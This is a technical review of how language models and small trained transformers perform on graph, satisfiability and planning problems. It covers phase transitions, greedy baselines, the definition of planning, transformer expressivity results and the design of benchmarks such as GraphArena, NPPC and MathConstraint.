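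Solvers take longest near the transition. Below it, solutions are so common that a solver's first choices usually lead to one. Far above it, contradictions turn up after a few choices, so the solver can quickly show that no solution exists. Near the transition, a bad early choice may lead to a contradiction only after many more choices, and the solver then has to go back and try again.

This is a problem for anyone who tests models on random formulas. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, point out that away from the transition, a program can predict with high accuracy whether a formula has a solution from the ratio of clauses to variables alone. They therefore limited their own tests, which use logic problems written in English, to settings where between 35% and 65% of random problems have a solution.

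Coloring has a similar transition. Large random graphs with an average of fewer than about 4.7 neighbors per node can almost always be colored with three colors, while denser ones almost never can. The coloring graphs in *NPHardEval* go from an average of 2 neighbors per node at level 1 to 3.2 at level 10. If a question allows three colors, graphs this sparse can usually be colored, and a coloring is not hard to find. The transition is less sharp in graphs this small, but the graphs still get larger at higher levels without getting close to the density where three-coloring is hardest.

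Hamiltonian cycle problems, by contrast, are seldom hard on random graphs near the transition. In a random graph with n nodes, the transition comes when nodes have about ln n + ln ln n neighbors on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 3.7 for 15 nodes and 8.8 for 1,000. Every node on a cycle needs at least two edges, and in large random graphs a Hamiltonian cycle almost always exists once every node has two. When there is no cycle, we can therefore usually prove it by pointing to a node with fewer than two edges. Good heuristics tend to find a cycle quickly when there is one. A model could answer most yes-or-no questions about these graphs by counting the edges at each node, without looking for a cycle. A tester who wants hard Hamiltonian cycle problems has to construct the graphs more deliberately.

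### Language models at the 3-SAT transition

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo and several other models on both sides of the 3-SAT transition. The formulas had at most 10 variables and from 1 to 11 clauses per variable. Some prompts presented a formula as lists of numbers. Others presented it as a restaurant order, with a dish for each variable and a diner for each clause. The model had to choose dishes so that, for every diner, at least one dish they liked was ordered or at least one they disliked was left out.

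The models had to give a satisfying assignment or report that none exists. GPT-4 Turbo did well when there were few clauses or very many, but its accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region between them. It stayed low there even when worked examples were added to the prompt. The other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, got worse as the number of clauses rose and didn't improve again when there were very many. Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models are incapable of true reasoning.

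Hazra, Venturato and colleagues revised this the following year in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), where they ran a similar test on newer models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 again fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored higher in the hard region than the other four did in the easy regions.

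R1 also did about equally well on formulas with many satisfying assignments and formulas with few. The other models did better when there were many, as we would expect if they were partly guessing. With 10 variables, a random assignment satisfies a 10-clause formula about 26% of the time and a 43-clause formula, which is close to the transition, about 0.3% of the time.

The 2025 study also included 2-SAT, in which each clause has only two variables. 2-SAT is in P, a class that theorists consider easy, yet most models still scored lower when the ratio of clauses to variables was near one, where 2-SAT has its own transition. R1 was almost perfect at every ratio.

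Hazra and colleagues also read some of the chains of thought and concluded that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning" but that its search is unreliable. R1 tried a value for a variable, worked out what followed, and went back when it reached a contradiction, while GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. But R1 sometimes stopped before trying every option, and in one case it accounted for only 47 of 48 clauses. In the hard region, it often correctly classified a formula as solvable but failed to find a solution.

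The failures of a few models were too little evidence for the 2024 conclusion that language models in general have this limit, and R1 was a counterexample within a year. The R1 result is also limited. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, so "hard" here means hard relative to other tiny formulas. The transition also gets sharper as formulas grow, so at ten variables it is still gradual.

High scores far above the transition are also weak evidence of reasoning. Formulas there are long and nearly all unsatisfiable, so a model can do well by treating a long prompt as a sign that the answer is no. Hazra and colleagues suspect that some models do this. The hard region is more informative because guessing from length fails there. Even so, many formulas in the hard region have no solution, so a script that always replied "none exists" would probably have beaten the weaker models, which scored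 only 10% because they kept proposing assignments that didn't work.

### When a greedy rule is enough

Greedy coloring takes the nodes in some order and gives each one the lowest-numbered color not already used by a neighbor. If four nodes are connected in a row, A-B-C-D, the order A, B, C, D gives them colors 1, 2, 1, 2, which is optimal. In the order A, D, B, C, both A and D get color 1. B is next to A, so it gets 2. C is next to B and D, which have colors 2 and 1, so it needs a third color. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 lead to three colors.

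Every graph has at least one order in which greedy coloring is optimal. One such order lists all the nodes that have color 1 in a best coloring, then all those with color 2, and so on. Finding such an order is hard without already knowing a best coloring. A common rule is to start with the nodes that have the most neighbors. In the row of four, B and C come first and get colors 1 and 2. A then gets 2 and D gets 1, so two colors are enough.

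In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) compared this greedy rule with language models. Their dataset, EHOP, contains coloring, knapsack and traveling salesman problems in textbook wording and in several everyday rewordings. For the textbook version of coloring, they generated 150 random graphs with 4 to 9 nodes and used an exact solver to find the smallest number of colors each one needed. The greedy rule found an optimal coloring for 98.0% of the graphs, compared with 60.7% for GPT-4o (August 2024) with a chain of thought and 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

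R1's perfect score is therefore not evidence that it searched, since a rule that never revises a choice does almost as well. To separate the two, Duchnowski and colleagues made a second set from graphs on which the greedy rule fails. GPT-4o solved 25% of these and R1 solved 98%. For the other two problems they used different greedy rules. The knapsack rule takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first, and the salesman rule always goes to the nearest unvisited city. This table gives the percentage of problems solved optimally, first on the random sets and then on the sets where greedy fails:

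| Problem | Greedy, random | GPT-4o, random | R1, random | GPT-4o, greedy fails | R1, greedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring | 98.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 98.0 |
| Knapsack | 75.3 | 48.0 | 62.7 | 18.0 | 48.7 |
| Traveling salesman | 30.7 | 31.3 | 34.7 | 24.7 | 32.0 |

Duchnowski and colleagues take GPT-4o's lower scores on the harder sets as further evidence that it mainly follows a greedy strategy. That may be right, but the two coloring sets also differ in graph size. The greedy rule almost never fails on graphs with 4 or 5 nodes, so the harder coloring set contains only graphs with 6 to 9 nodes, and some of the fall from 60.7% to 25% must come from the larger graphs. GPT-4o was also limited to 1,024 tokens per reply, which left little room for trying alternatives. Even greedy coloring in a random order solved 45% of the harder set, 20 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

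The evidence about R1's coloring is stronger. If R1 had relied on the greedy rule, its score on the second set would have fallen sharply, but it lost only two points. This rules out the greedy rule but doesn't show which method R1 used instead. With nine nodes or fewer, trying many colorings one after another could be enough.

The nearest-city rule already fails on about 70% of the random salesman problems, so the two salesman sets are much alike and scores barely changed between them. Coloring and traveling salesman are both NP-hard, and the random sets for both had 4 to 9 nodes or cities, yet R1 solved every coloring problem and only about a third of the salesman problems. Neither complexity class nor the number of nodes explains that gap. Greedy scores predict difficulty better. On the random sets, the three kinds of problem rank in the same order by how often the greedy method, GPT-4o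 and R1 solved them. Three kinds are too few to establish a rule, but a greedy baseline takes only a few lines of code, and without one, readers would greatly overrate a score of 98% on random coloring problems.

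## What planning means here, and what counts as pattern matching

DeepSeek-R1 colored almost every graph on which the greedy rule fails. Saying that it "planned" or that it "matched patterns from its training data" is too vague to test without further definition. Automated planning, the branch of AI that builds software for finding sequences of actions, has an exact definition of planning, but graph coloring barely fits it. "Pattern matching" has no agreed definition, and people use it for at least four different claims.

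### Planning as the planning field defines it

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) define classical planning in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A classical planning problem has a finite set of states, a known starting state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, rules for which actions apply in each state, a function that gives the state each action leads to, and a cost for each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state, where each action applies in the state in which it is taken.

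Hamiltonian path fits this well. On the pentagon with the diagonal AC, a state is the current node and the set of nodes already visited. An action is a move along an edge to an unvisited node, and the goal is any state in which all five nodes have been visited. Suppose the path starts at A. Moving to B or E leaves a way to finish, but moving to C doesn't. From C the path can go to B, where it gets stuck with D and E unvisited, or through D to E, where it gets stuck with B unvisited. The mistake is the first move, but the path doesn't get stuck until one or two moves later. Shortest path fits too, with the current node as the state and each move adding the length of its edge to the total to be minimized.

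Coloring, by contrast, is a constraint problem, in which the task is to find values for some variables so that every condition holds. We can write down the five colors of a valid coloring in 120 orders, and all of them end in the same coloring. We could treat partial colorings as states and "give C color 3" as an action, but the order of the actions would carry no information. Katz and colleagues warn against treating such problems as planning, and advise checking whether the order of decisions matters. They note that satisfiability and Sudoku can also take the form of planning problems, but that solvers built for logical formulas or constraints make better baselines. The order does matter to the greedy rule for coloring, but it has no effect on which colorings are valid. Maximum flow is also a constraint problem, since the answer is a number for each edge, subject to the capacities and to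 the condition that whatever enters a junction also leaves it.

The conference slides for the paper put the point in one line: "A multi-step task is not automatically a planning problem."

The border between planning and constraint satisfaction is not sharp. Hamiltonian path can also be written as a constraint problem, in which each node gets a position from 1 to 5 and nodes in consecutive positions must share an edge. Planning software has used this kind of translation since the 1990s, when a method called SAT-plan began turning planning tasks into logical formulas. *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), counts a task as planning if it involves explicit states, reasoning about outcomes, a goal, and building sequences or policies within constraints. It also lists graph coloring among the planning puzzles, although graph coloring needs no sequence. This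 usage is common in work on language models, so a claim that a model "plans" may be based only on its ability to satisfy constraints.

### Planning, search and following an algorithm

Search with backtracking means trying an option, following its consequences, and returning to try another if it fails. It is a method, while planning is a kind of problem, and either can occur without the other. Coloring a difficult graph usually takes search but involves no planning. Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks into a given arrangement, takes no search if any valid plan is acceptable, because a solver can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Katz and colleagues call such a recipe a generalized policy, and they caution against treating success on problems like this as evidence about planning as a whole. The recipe can waste moves,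 and finding a Blocksworld plan with the fewest moves is NP-complete. Planning problems in general, when written in the field's standard languages, are PSPACE-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that this is harder than NP, which would make even the hard graph problems easier than planning in general.

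A solver can also carry out a known algorithm that involves no guessing. Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths takes careful bookkeeping, but it never revises the distance to a node after settling it. Choosing among algorithms is a separate skill, which includes recognizing that a question about deliveries is a traveling salesman problem, or that using a table of partial routes will be faster than listing every tour.

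| Problem | Answer | Does the order of decisions matter? | A method that always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | A route | Yes | Dijkstra's algorithm, without backtracking |
| Maximum flow | A number for each edge | No | A fast algorithm that adds flow route by route and can redirect earlier flow |
| Hamiltonian path | A route | Yes | Search with backtracking |
| Coloring, three or more colors | A color for each node | No | Search with backtracking |

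We can't tell from a correct answer which of these a model did, and it may have done none of them. Since 18 of the pentagon's 243 three-color assignments are valid, guessing at random and checking each guess would take 13.5 tries on average. Katz and colleagues grant that generating and checking is practical when valid solutions are common among the guesses. They expect it to fail on many planning problems, where valid plans become extremely rare as the plans get longer.

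### The benchmarks' own labels

Two graph benchmarks sort their tasks by the kind of thinking they are supposed to require. In GraphArena, Tang and colleagues call four polynomial-time tasks "direct algorithmic reasoning", in which the model executes an established procedure step by step. They call six NP-complete tasks "meta algorithmic planning", where planning means analyzing the problem and choosing a suitable algorithm.

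GraphArena's "execution" and "planning" labels fit its tasks poorly and actually divide them by complexity class. It labels shortest distance as execution, though this is a planning problem in the classical sense. It labels maximum clique and smallest vertex cover as planning, though the solutions are sets of nodes in no particular order. A model has to choose an algorithm even for shortest distance, and it can approach a clique problem on eight nodes by executing an exhaustive search.

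Tang and colleagues conclude that models excel at direct algorithmic reasoning but struggle with meta algorithmic planning, but their scores don't quite support this. On the larger NP-complete problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) gave an optimal answer 7.2% of the time, a feasible but suboptimal one 44.7% of the time, and an infeasible one 47.0% of the time. A poor choice of algorithm explains only the suboptimal answers. For example, a greedy rule that adds a node only if it has edges to all the nodes chosen so far will always return a clique, though perhaps a small one. So nearly half of the answers failed for some other reason, such as misapplying the method or misreading the graph.

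GrAlgoBench, the benchmark in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, has three categories of three tasks each:

| Category | Meant to involve | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Listing all candidates | Most neighbors; heaviest triangle; maximum clique |
| Exploration | Trying paths and recovering from dead ends | Counting heavy root-to-leaf paths in a tree; counting nodes within k steps; diameter |
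| Intuition | Greedy choices | Largest k-core; minimum spanning tree; the node that reaches the fewest others within a distance limit |

(The diameter is the largest of all the shortest distances between two nodes. A k-core is a group in which every node has at least k neighbors inside the group. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes.)

The benchmark's developers note that one problem can allow several approaches. Shortest path, for example, could fit any of the three categories. To categorize the tasks, they generated 300 random graphs for each candidate task, collected reasoning models' replies, and had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, classify the algorithm in each reply. Three postgraduate students reviewed a subset and agreed almost completely. The developers then kept nine tasks with fairly clear results.

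This makes the labels a record of what certain models wrote, and a later model could solve the same task differently. The names also fit the tasks poorly. None of the exploration tasks requires a decision that can turn out to be wrong. To count the nodes within k steps, for example, a model can list the nodes one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, without ever undoing a step. A low exploration score on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can search. "Intuition" is a strange name for algorithms that have proofs of optimality and need long, exact bookkeeping. On graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, the consensus answer of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, was right for 52% of the enumeration problems, 51% of the exploration problems and 26% of the intuition problems. The only NP-hard task of the nine, maximum clique, is in the enumeration group.

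### Four claims behind "pattern matching"

The narrowest claim is that a model has seen the same problem before and recalls the answer. This happens with public test sets. Katz and colleagues point out that the Game of 24, a popular set of number puzzles, came from a website, so the answers may be in the training data. If recall explains a score, the score should drop when testers replace the published problems with new ones from the same generator. An unchanged score would refute the claim. The claim is implausible for random graphs because there are 2^91 possible graphs on 14 named nodes.

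A model may instead recall a procedure, such as greedy coloring, and apply it to a graph it has never seen. It should then succeed on any new graph the procedure can handle, if it has room to write out the steps, and fail where the procedure fails. Some of the coloring problems from Duchnowski and colleagues test this, because greedy coloring fails on them. A tester could also change the rules, for example by requiring a Hamiltonian path to alternate between red and blue edges. A model that only knows a procedure for the standard problem should then do much worse, even on graphs of the same size.

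A model uses a statistical shortcut when it responds to a feature that tends to accompany the right answer but doesn't guarantee it. For Hamiltonian cycles, one such feature is that every node has at least two edges. To test for this shortcut, we need graphs that have the feature but no Hamiltonian cycle. In two triangles that share a single node, for example, every node has at least two edges, but a cycle through all five nodes would have to pass through the shared node twice. A model that relied on counting edges would wrongly answer "yes". If a model stays accurate on many such graphs, this shortcut doesn't explain its accuracy, though another might.

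The remaining claim is that the model imitates the look of a solution, writing phrases like "let me check" and "going back" in steps that don't help it reach the answer. If so, we would expect many of the intermediate statements to be false for the graph in question, and the final answer to stay the same when a tester alters one of the steps and lets the model continue. True statements that the later text depends on would count against the claim.

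Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models score highly on test data that resembles their training data, but their scores quickly decline on other data. Lappin concludes that they apply powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning, and draws a similar conclusion about planning. The decline doesn't show which kind of pattern is at work. Recall of instances or a statistical shortcut would produce it, but so could a general procedure that the model executes less reliably on unfamiliar wording.

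### Models as approximate retrieval

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that language models can't plan. It describes a language model as a giant external memory with no guarantee of truth. In this account, retrieval is approximate because the model reconstructs something resembling the plans in its training data instead of looking up a stored one.

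In their account, solving a planning task requires both knowledge of the domain (the actions, their conditions and effects, and the usual recipes) and the ability to assemble this knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. Models can supply much of the knowledge but can't do the assembly. They say people overlook the difference because the plans people ask for, such as wedding plans, aren't meant to be executed exactly as written.

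Their main evidence is that, in a set of standard planning domains, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans on average ran without errors and reached the goal. The model did better when testers simplified the domains so that actions no longer interacted, as we would expect if its weak point were assembling actions into a plan. It did worse when testers disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to planning software.

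They also argue that because a model spends the same time on each token regardless of how hard the question is, it "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own." Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of facts. No algorithm is guaranteed to settle every such question, yet the model would answer as quickly as usual. They add that a chain of thought essentially changes the original prompt or training.

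They still think models can be useful for planning. They propose that a model suggest candidate plans and external verifiers test them, which would guarantee that any accepted plan is correct.

The usual reply is that applying a learned procedure to new cases is reasoning. Someone doing long division uses a method remembered from school, but nobody would say they retrieved the answer from memory. Planning software also follows procedures that its programmers wrote. If following a procedure supplied by someone else didn't count as reasoning, the software that Kambhampati and colleagues use as their standard wouldn't be reasoning either.

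The reply works against anyone who treats all learned methods as retrieval, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4's results changed when the blocks were renamed, which wouldn't happen with a planning program. The disagreement is therefore about how general and reliable the learned procedure is, which testers can measure. The 2024 results are out of date on this question because they come from models trained without reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. On 3-SAT formulas, R1 tried values and went back after contradictions. It did this unreliably, but this is the kind of assembly that Kambhampati and colleagues thought was missing. The internal Claude model that found a new algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026 can't have retrieved it from the literature, since most theorists had assumed that no such algorithm existed.

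### What a transformer can compute

The argument from computing time has an exact counterpart in complexity theory. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers in which each token can use information from earlier tokens. A model that has to answer immediately can do only as much sequential work as its layers allow. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place such transformers inside a small class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of components that is polynomial in the input length.

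Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the model may write intermediate tokens first. The answer depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
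| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
| About n² | Among other things, whether a route leads from one node to another along one-way edges |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Under standard conjectures, the first two rows exclude the one-way route problem.

The proof of the last row has two parts. Merrill and Sabharwal first show that a transformer can solve every problem in P by having it simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each intermediate token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the position, then looks for the last token that recorded a write there. The second part shows that the transformer can solve only problems in P. Producing one token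 takes a polynomial amount of work, so producing polynomially many does too.

So Kambhampati and colleagues are right about a transformer that answers immediately, but their argument doesn't apply to one that writes out its work. However, the theorem shows only that suitable network weights exist, not that training will find them. It also uses an idealized form of attention, a slightly modified network, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text.

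If P differs from NP, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can decide for every graph whether three colors are enough. With no limit on the chain's length, transformers can decide this, because they can simulate any Turing machine, including one that tries all the colorings.

NP-hardness implies nothing about the difficulty of a graph with 20 nodes, because an exponential can be smaller than a polynomial at small sizes. For n = 20, 2^n is about 1.05 million while n^5 is 3.2 million, and 2^n only overtakes n^5 at n = 23. NP-hardness therefore doesn't explain why a model fails to color a 20-node graph, and a model that succeeds hasn't overcome it.

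### The path-star task

Theory does not settle whether a transformer learns to search through training. Several groups have studied this by training small networks only on graph problems, which gives them full control over the training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used a star-shaped graph in which several arms of equal length lead out from a start node. The model reads the edges in random order, along with the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path between them. Suppose the arms are S-A-B and S-C-D and the goal is D. The only difficult step is choosing C after S, because each later node follows from a single edge. The model can find C by following both arms from S to see which one reaches D, or by tracing the single path back from D.

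Three networks were each trained on 200,000 examples with the same graph shape and random node labels: a small transformer trained from scratch, the older pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they were right only about as often as random guessing among the arms, or 20% of the time with five arms.

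Bachmann and Nagarajan trace this to teacher forcing, the usual training method, in which the network sees the correct path up to the node it is learning to predict. After S-C it can find D by looking up the edge that starts at C. It learns this shortcut quickly and then no longer needs to work out the path from the goal, except for the first step. That step is a single token, which gives too little feedback to learn a method with many parts.

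They tested the explanation by placing a randomly chosen first node in the network's path. For most graph shapes, the network followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not the goal was there. This test clearly demonstrates a statistical shortcut because it breaks the link between the cue and the right answer and shows which one the network follows. When they trained networks to write the path backward from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task. Hiding the correct path during training also worked on some of the easier graphs.

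The paper's wider claim was that next-token prediction itself may be a poor way to learn planning. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, called this unfounded or at least extremely limited. Frydenlund's networks also failed on the original task, even with only nine nodes and a constant supply of new examples. But several small changes made the task learnable, such as hiding some of the earlier path nodes during training or having the network rank all the remaining path nodes at once. Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they make the network practice parts of the backward reconstruction. Learning still got harder as the graphs grew.

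Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that ordinary next-token transformers can learn the original task if they also train on predicting the graph's description and see enough examples. The number of examples they needed rose steeply with graph size, up to a cap of 50 million, and much faster than for diffusion models, which start with a fully masked answer and can fill in its positions in any order. The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the start. When the researchers asked both kinds of model for the reversed path, the difference in training examples disappeared. The path-star failure therefore reflects how much a certain training setup can learn from limited data, and is no reason to think that next-token models can't look ahead.

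### Small transformers that learn to search

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used more varied graphs, with one-way edges and no cycles. The network had to name the next node on a path from a start node to a goal. Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search from the start before it can tell which neighbor leads to the goal. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is nearly always 1 or 2, so a network trained on them seldom has to search far. The researchers therefore also built a "balanced" training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help.

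The networks had six layers and were trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The network trained on ordinary random graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included such cases. The network trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on all the test sets. Another network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but no higher.

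To find out what the successful networks computed, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights, which control how much one token draws on another, and traced the effect on the output. They found the same algorithm for almost all examples. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so if C is in A's set and E is in C's set, E joins A's set. The distance covered can double with every layer. This is real search, from all nodes at once and without backtracking, and it refutes the general claim that transformers can only learn shortcuts.

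The title refers to the difficulty networks had with larger graphs. For a network of fixed size, the share of training runs that succeeded fell toward zero as the maximum number of nodes rose. Bigger networks didn't learn graphs of 31 nodes more reliably. Saparov and colleagues also tested a form of chain of thought based on depth-first search, which follows a path until it gets stuck and then backs up. The input included the nodes visited so far, and the network predicted the next one. Three layers were enough for this at every graph size they tried, but larger graphs were again harder to learn.

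They conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. This extrapolates far from small networks trained only on search problems, and they acknowledge that much larger models might acquire the ability. They also suggest remedying the problem with a curriculum that moves from easy to hard examples or with looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

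*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn depth-first search on trees in two stages. After training on trees of depth 1, it fails on deeper ones because it doesn't back up from an inner node after trying all the branches there. It learns to do this from trees of depth 2, and the behavior carries over to deeper trees. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a related result for graphs with one-way edges, where the network learns from written-out search steps. Two layers are enough, and within them some components produce candidate moves forward while others produce a candidate step back. A one-layer network would have to be far larger to handle dense graphs. The proof assumes that the set of training graphs is symmetrical and that the first layer stays fixed.

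*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies whether a network trained with a certain number of loops can solve harder graphs by running more loops. The task is to say which nodes are connected. Loops should suit this task because repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix, derived from the graph, spreads information along the edges until it reaches every connected node. A network that had learned this single step could cover greater distances by repeating it, without learning new weights.

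## How scores change as the graphs grow

Like small networks trained only on graph problems, large language models score lower as the number of nodes rises, and the drop is often steep. Newer models do better than older ones on the same graphs, but none of the main benchmarks covers models from both 2023 and late 2026. We can only track the improvement over that period by comparing tests with different tasks and graph sizes.

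### Pieces of real networks with up to 50 nodes

The problems in NLGraph (2023) were short. Even a hard Hamiltonian path problem, with at most 20 nodes, took only a few hundred tokens.

Tang and colleagues thought that such benchmarks relied too much on random graphs and simple tasks. They built GraphArena from five real networks, which record joint publications, friendships, encyclopedia facts, flight routes and the bonds in molecules. The molecules were small enough to use whole. For the other networks, a script took a random walk that occasionally returned to its starting node, then kept the nodes it had visited most often. This produces more tightly linked neighborhoods than random graphs usually have.

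GraphArena has ten tasks with 500 small and 500 large graphs each, or 10,000 problems in total. "Large" means 20 to 50 nodes for shortest distance, 15 to 30 for maximum clique and smallest vertex cover, and only 10 to 20 for the traveling salesman problem. Tang and colleagues call the six harder tasks NP-complete, but as searches for the best answer they are NP-hard. The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the ten models solved optimally:

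| Model | Polynomial, small | Polynomial, large | NP-hard, small | NP-hard, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 82.2 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 76.9 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 61.2 | 31.6 | 36.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 28.5 | 9.4 | 20.2 | 1.9 |

None of the ten models reached 10% on the large NP-hard problems. Each model answered each problem only once, but every score is an average over at least 2,000 problems, so chance could shift it by a point or two either way.

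Claude gave a feasible answer to 74.4% of the small NP-hard problems and 51.9% of the large ones. The share of its feasible answers that were also optimal fell more sharply, from 64% on small graphs to 14% on large ones. GPT-4o did about as well as a greedy heuristic on small graphs and worse on large ones.

Models do worse on larger graphs even on problems that have fast algorithms. One polynomial-time task is to find a graph's diameter and give a path of that length. GPT-4o's answer was infeasible for 16% of graphs with 5 nodes and more than 80% of graphs with 30 nodes.

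The gap between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B is much wider here than on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where they scored 93.0% and 79.6%. A benchmark with adjustable size can separate models that look similar on an easier test, as long as its builders choose a size at which neither model scores near 0% or 100%.

### Ten levels, set with the help of model scores

NPPC, a generator Yang and colleagues published in 2025, uses ten levels instead of the two sizes. They tested ten models on 12 of its 25 problems, about half of which concern graphs, including three-coloring, Hamiltonian cycle, vertex cover and traveling salesman. Each model received 90 new instances of each problem at each level, 10,800 in all. With 90 instances, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a score near 50% and about 6 for a score near 10%.

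Scores fell on all 12 problems as the difficulty level rose, and nearly all were around 10% or lower at the top level. On 3-SAT, the models that Yang and colleagues ran through online services started at 80% or more, and all but one ended close to zero. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) declined most slowly but finished at 15% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) was the clearest exception. On the problem of finding a short string that contains every string on a list, it solved more than half of the instances at level 10, where the prompts exceeded 50,000 tokens and every other model scored below 20%.

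Across all the problems, DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both developers with two generations of a model in the test improved on the older one, with o3-mini beating o1-mini and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 beating the earlier version.

Yang and colleagues call NPPC "ever-scaling" and conclude that current models have not "crushed" it, but the way they set the difficulty levels weakens that conclusion. Experts chose the settings for each problem, such as the number of nodes, and the team then calibrated the scale on model scores so that models succeed more than 90% of the time at level 1 and less than 10% at level 10. Scores below 10% at level 10 are therefore true almost by definition and can't be treated as a finding about what models are unable to do.

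Yang and colleagues used model scores to help set the top level of difficulty. They stopped making the string problem harder, despite Claude's high score, because the other models had already dropped below 10%. They reply that the calibration is only a check afterward and has no influence on how the problems are generated. This is true of the script that builds the graphs, which doesn't use any model.

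The second claim is true but weak, because a program that generates multiplication problems with more and more digits is also "ever-scaling". Models can still solve every level in a fixed set, and then somebody has to add harder levels and test the models again. The 2026 journal version by Yang and colleagues still lists DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini and o3-mini as the strongest models, so its statement about "current models" applies to those of early 2025.

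The calibration does not distort comparisons between models on the same problem, since all of them face the same instances. Comparing levels across problems makes less sense, because level 5 in coloring and level 5 in vertex cover are not measured in a common unit of difficulty. Yang and colleagues doubt that a single principle could provide one.

### The benchmarks of 2026

*GraphOmni* (2026) has the most questions of the newer collections. According to *GTA*, it has 241,726 questions on six core tasks at three levels of difficulty, and it varies the text format of the graph and the style of the prompt. Claude 3.5 and o4-mini (April 2025) performed best overall, but with considerable room for improvement.

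*MathConstraint* tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Its graph problems, which are only part of the collection, include clique, vertex cover, coloring and the construction of graphs that avoid certain patterns. These are the percentages of fully correct answers without tools on the easier set of 266 instances and the harder set of 329:

| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
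| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 | 66.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 81.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 22.9 | 8.5 |

The ten leading models averaged 80.5% on the easier set and 42.0% on the harder one. The harder set uses larger settings, but its developers also included only instances that at least one leading model had failed. This filter lowers scores even when the problems themselves are no harder. Suppose that six models each solve 80% of a set of problems. If their failures are unrelated, all six solve about 26% of the problems, and removing those lowers the average score on the rest to 73%. If the six models always fail on the same problems, the filter keeps only those, and every model scores zero. The published scores don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the larger settings.

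Scores also depended heavily on the problem type. On the harder set, the twelve models averaged 61.1% on problems from a library for constructing graphs with special properties and 29.0% on the rest. *MathConstraint* attributes the gap to the number of valid answers, since many different graphs may satisfy the conditions, while the other problems often allow only one specific set of numbers.

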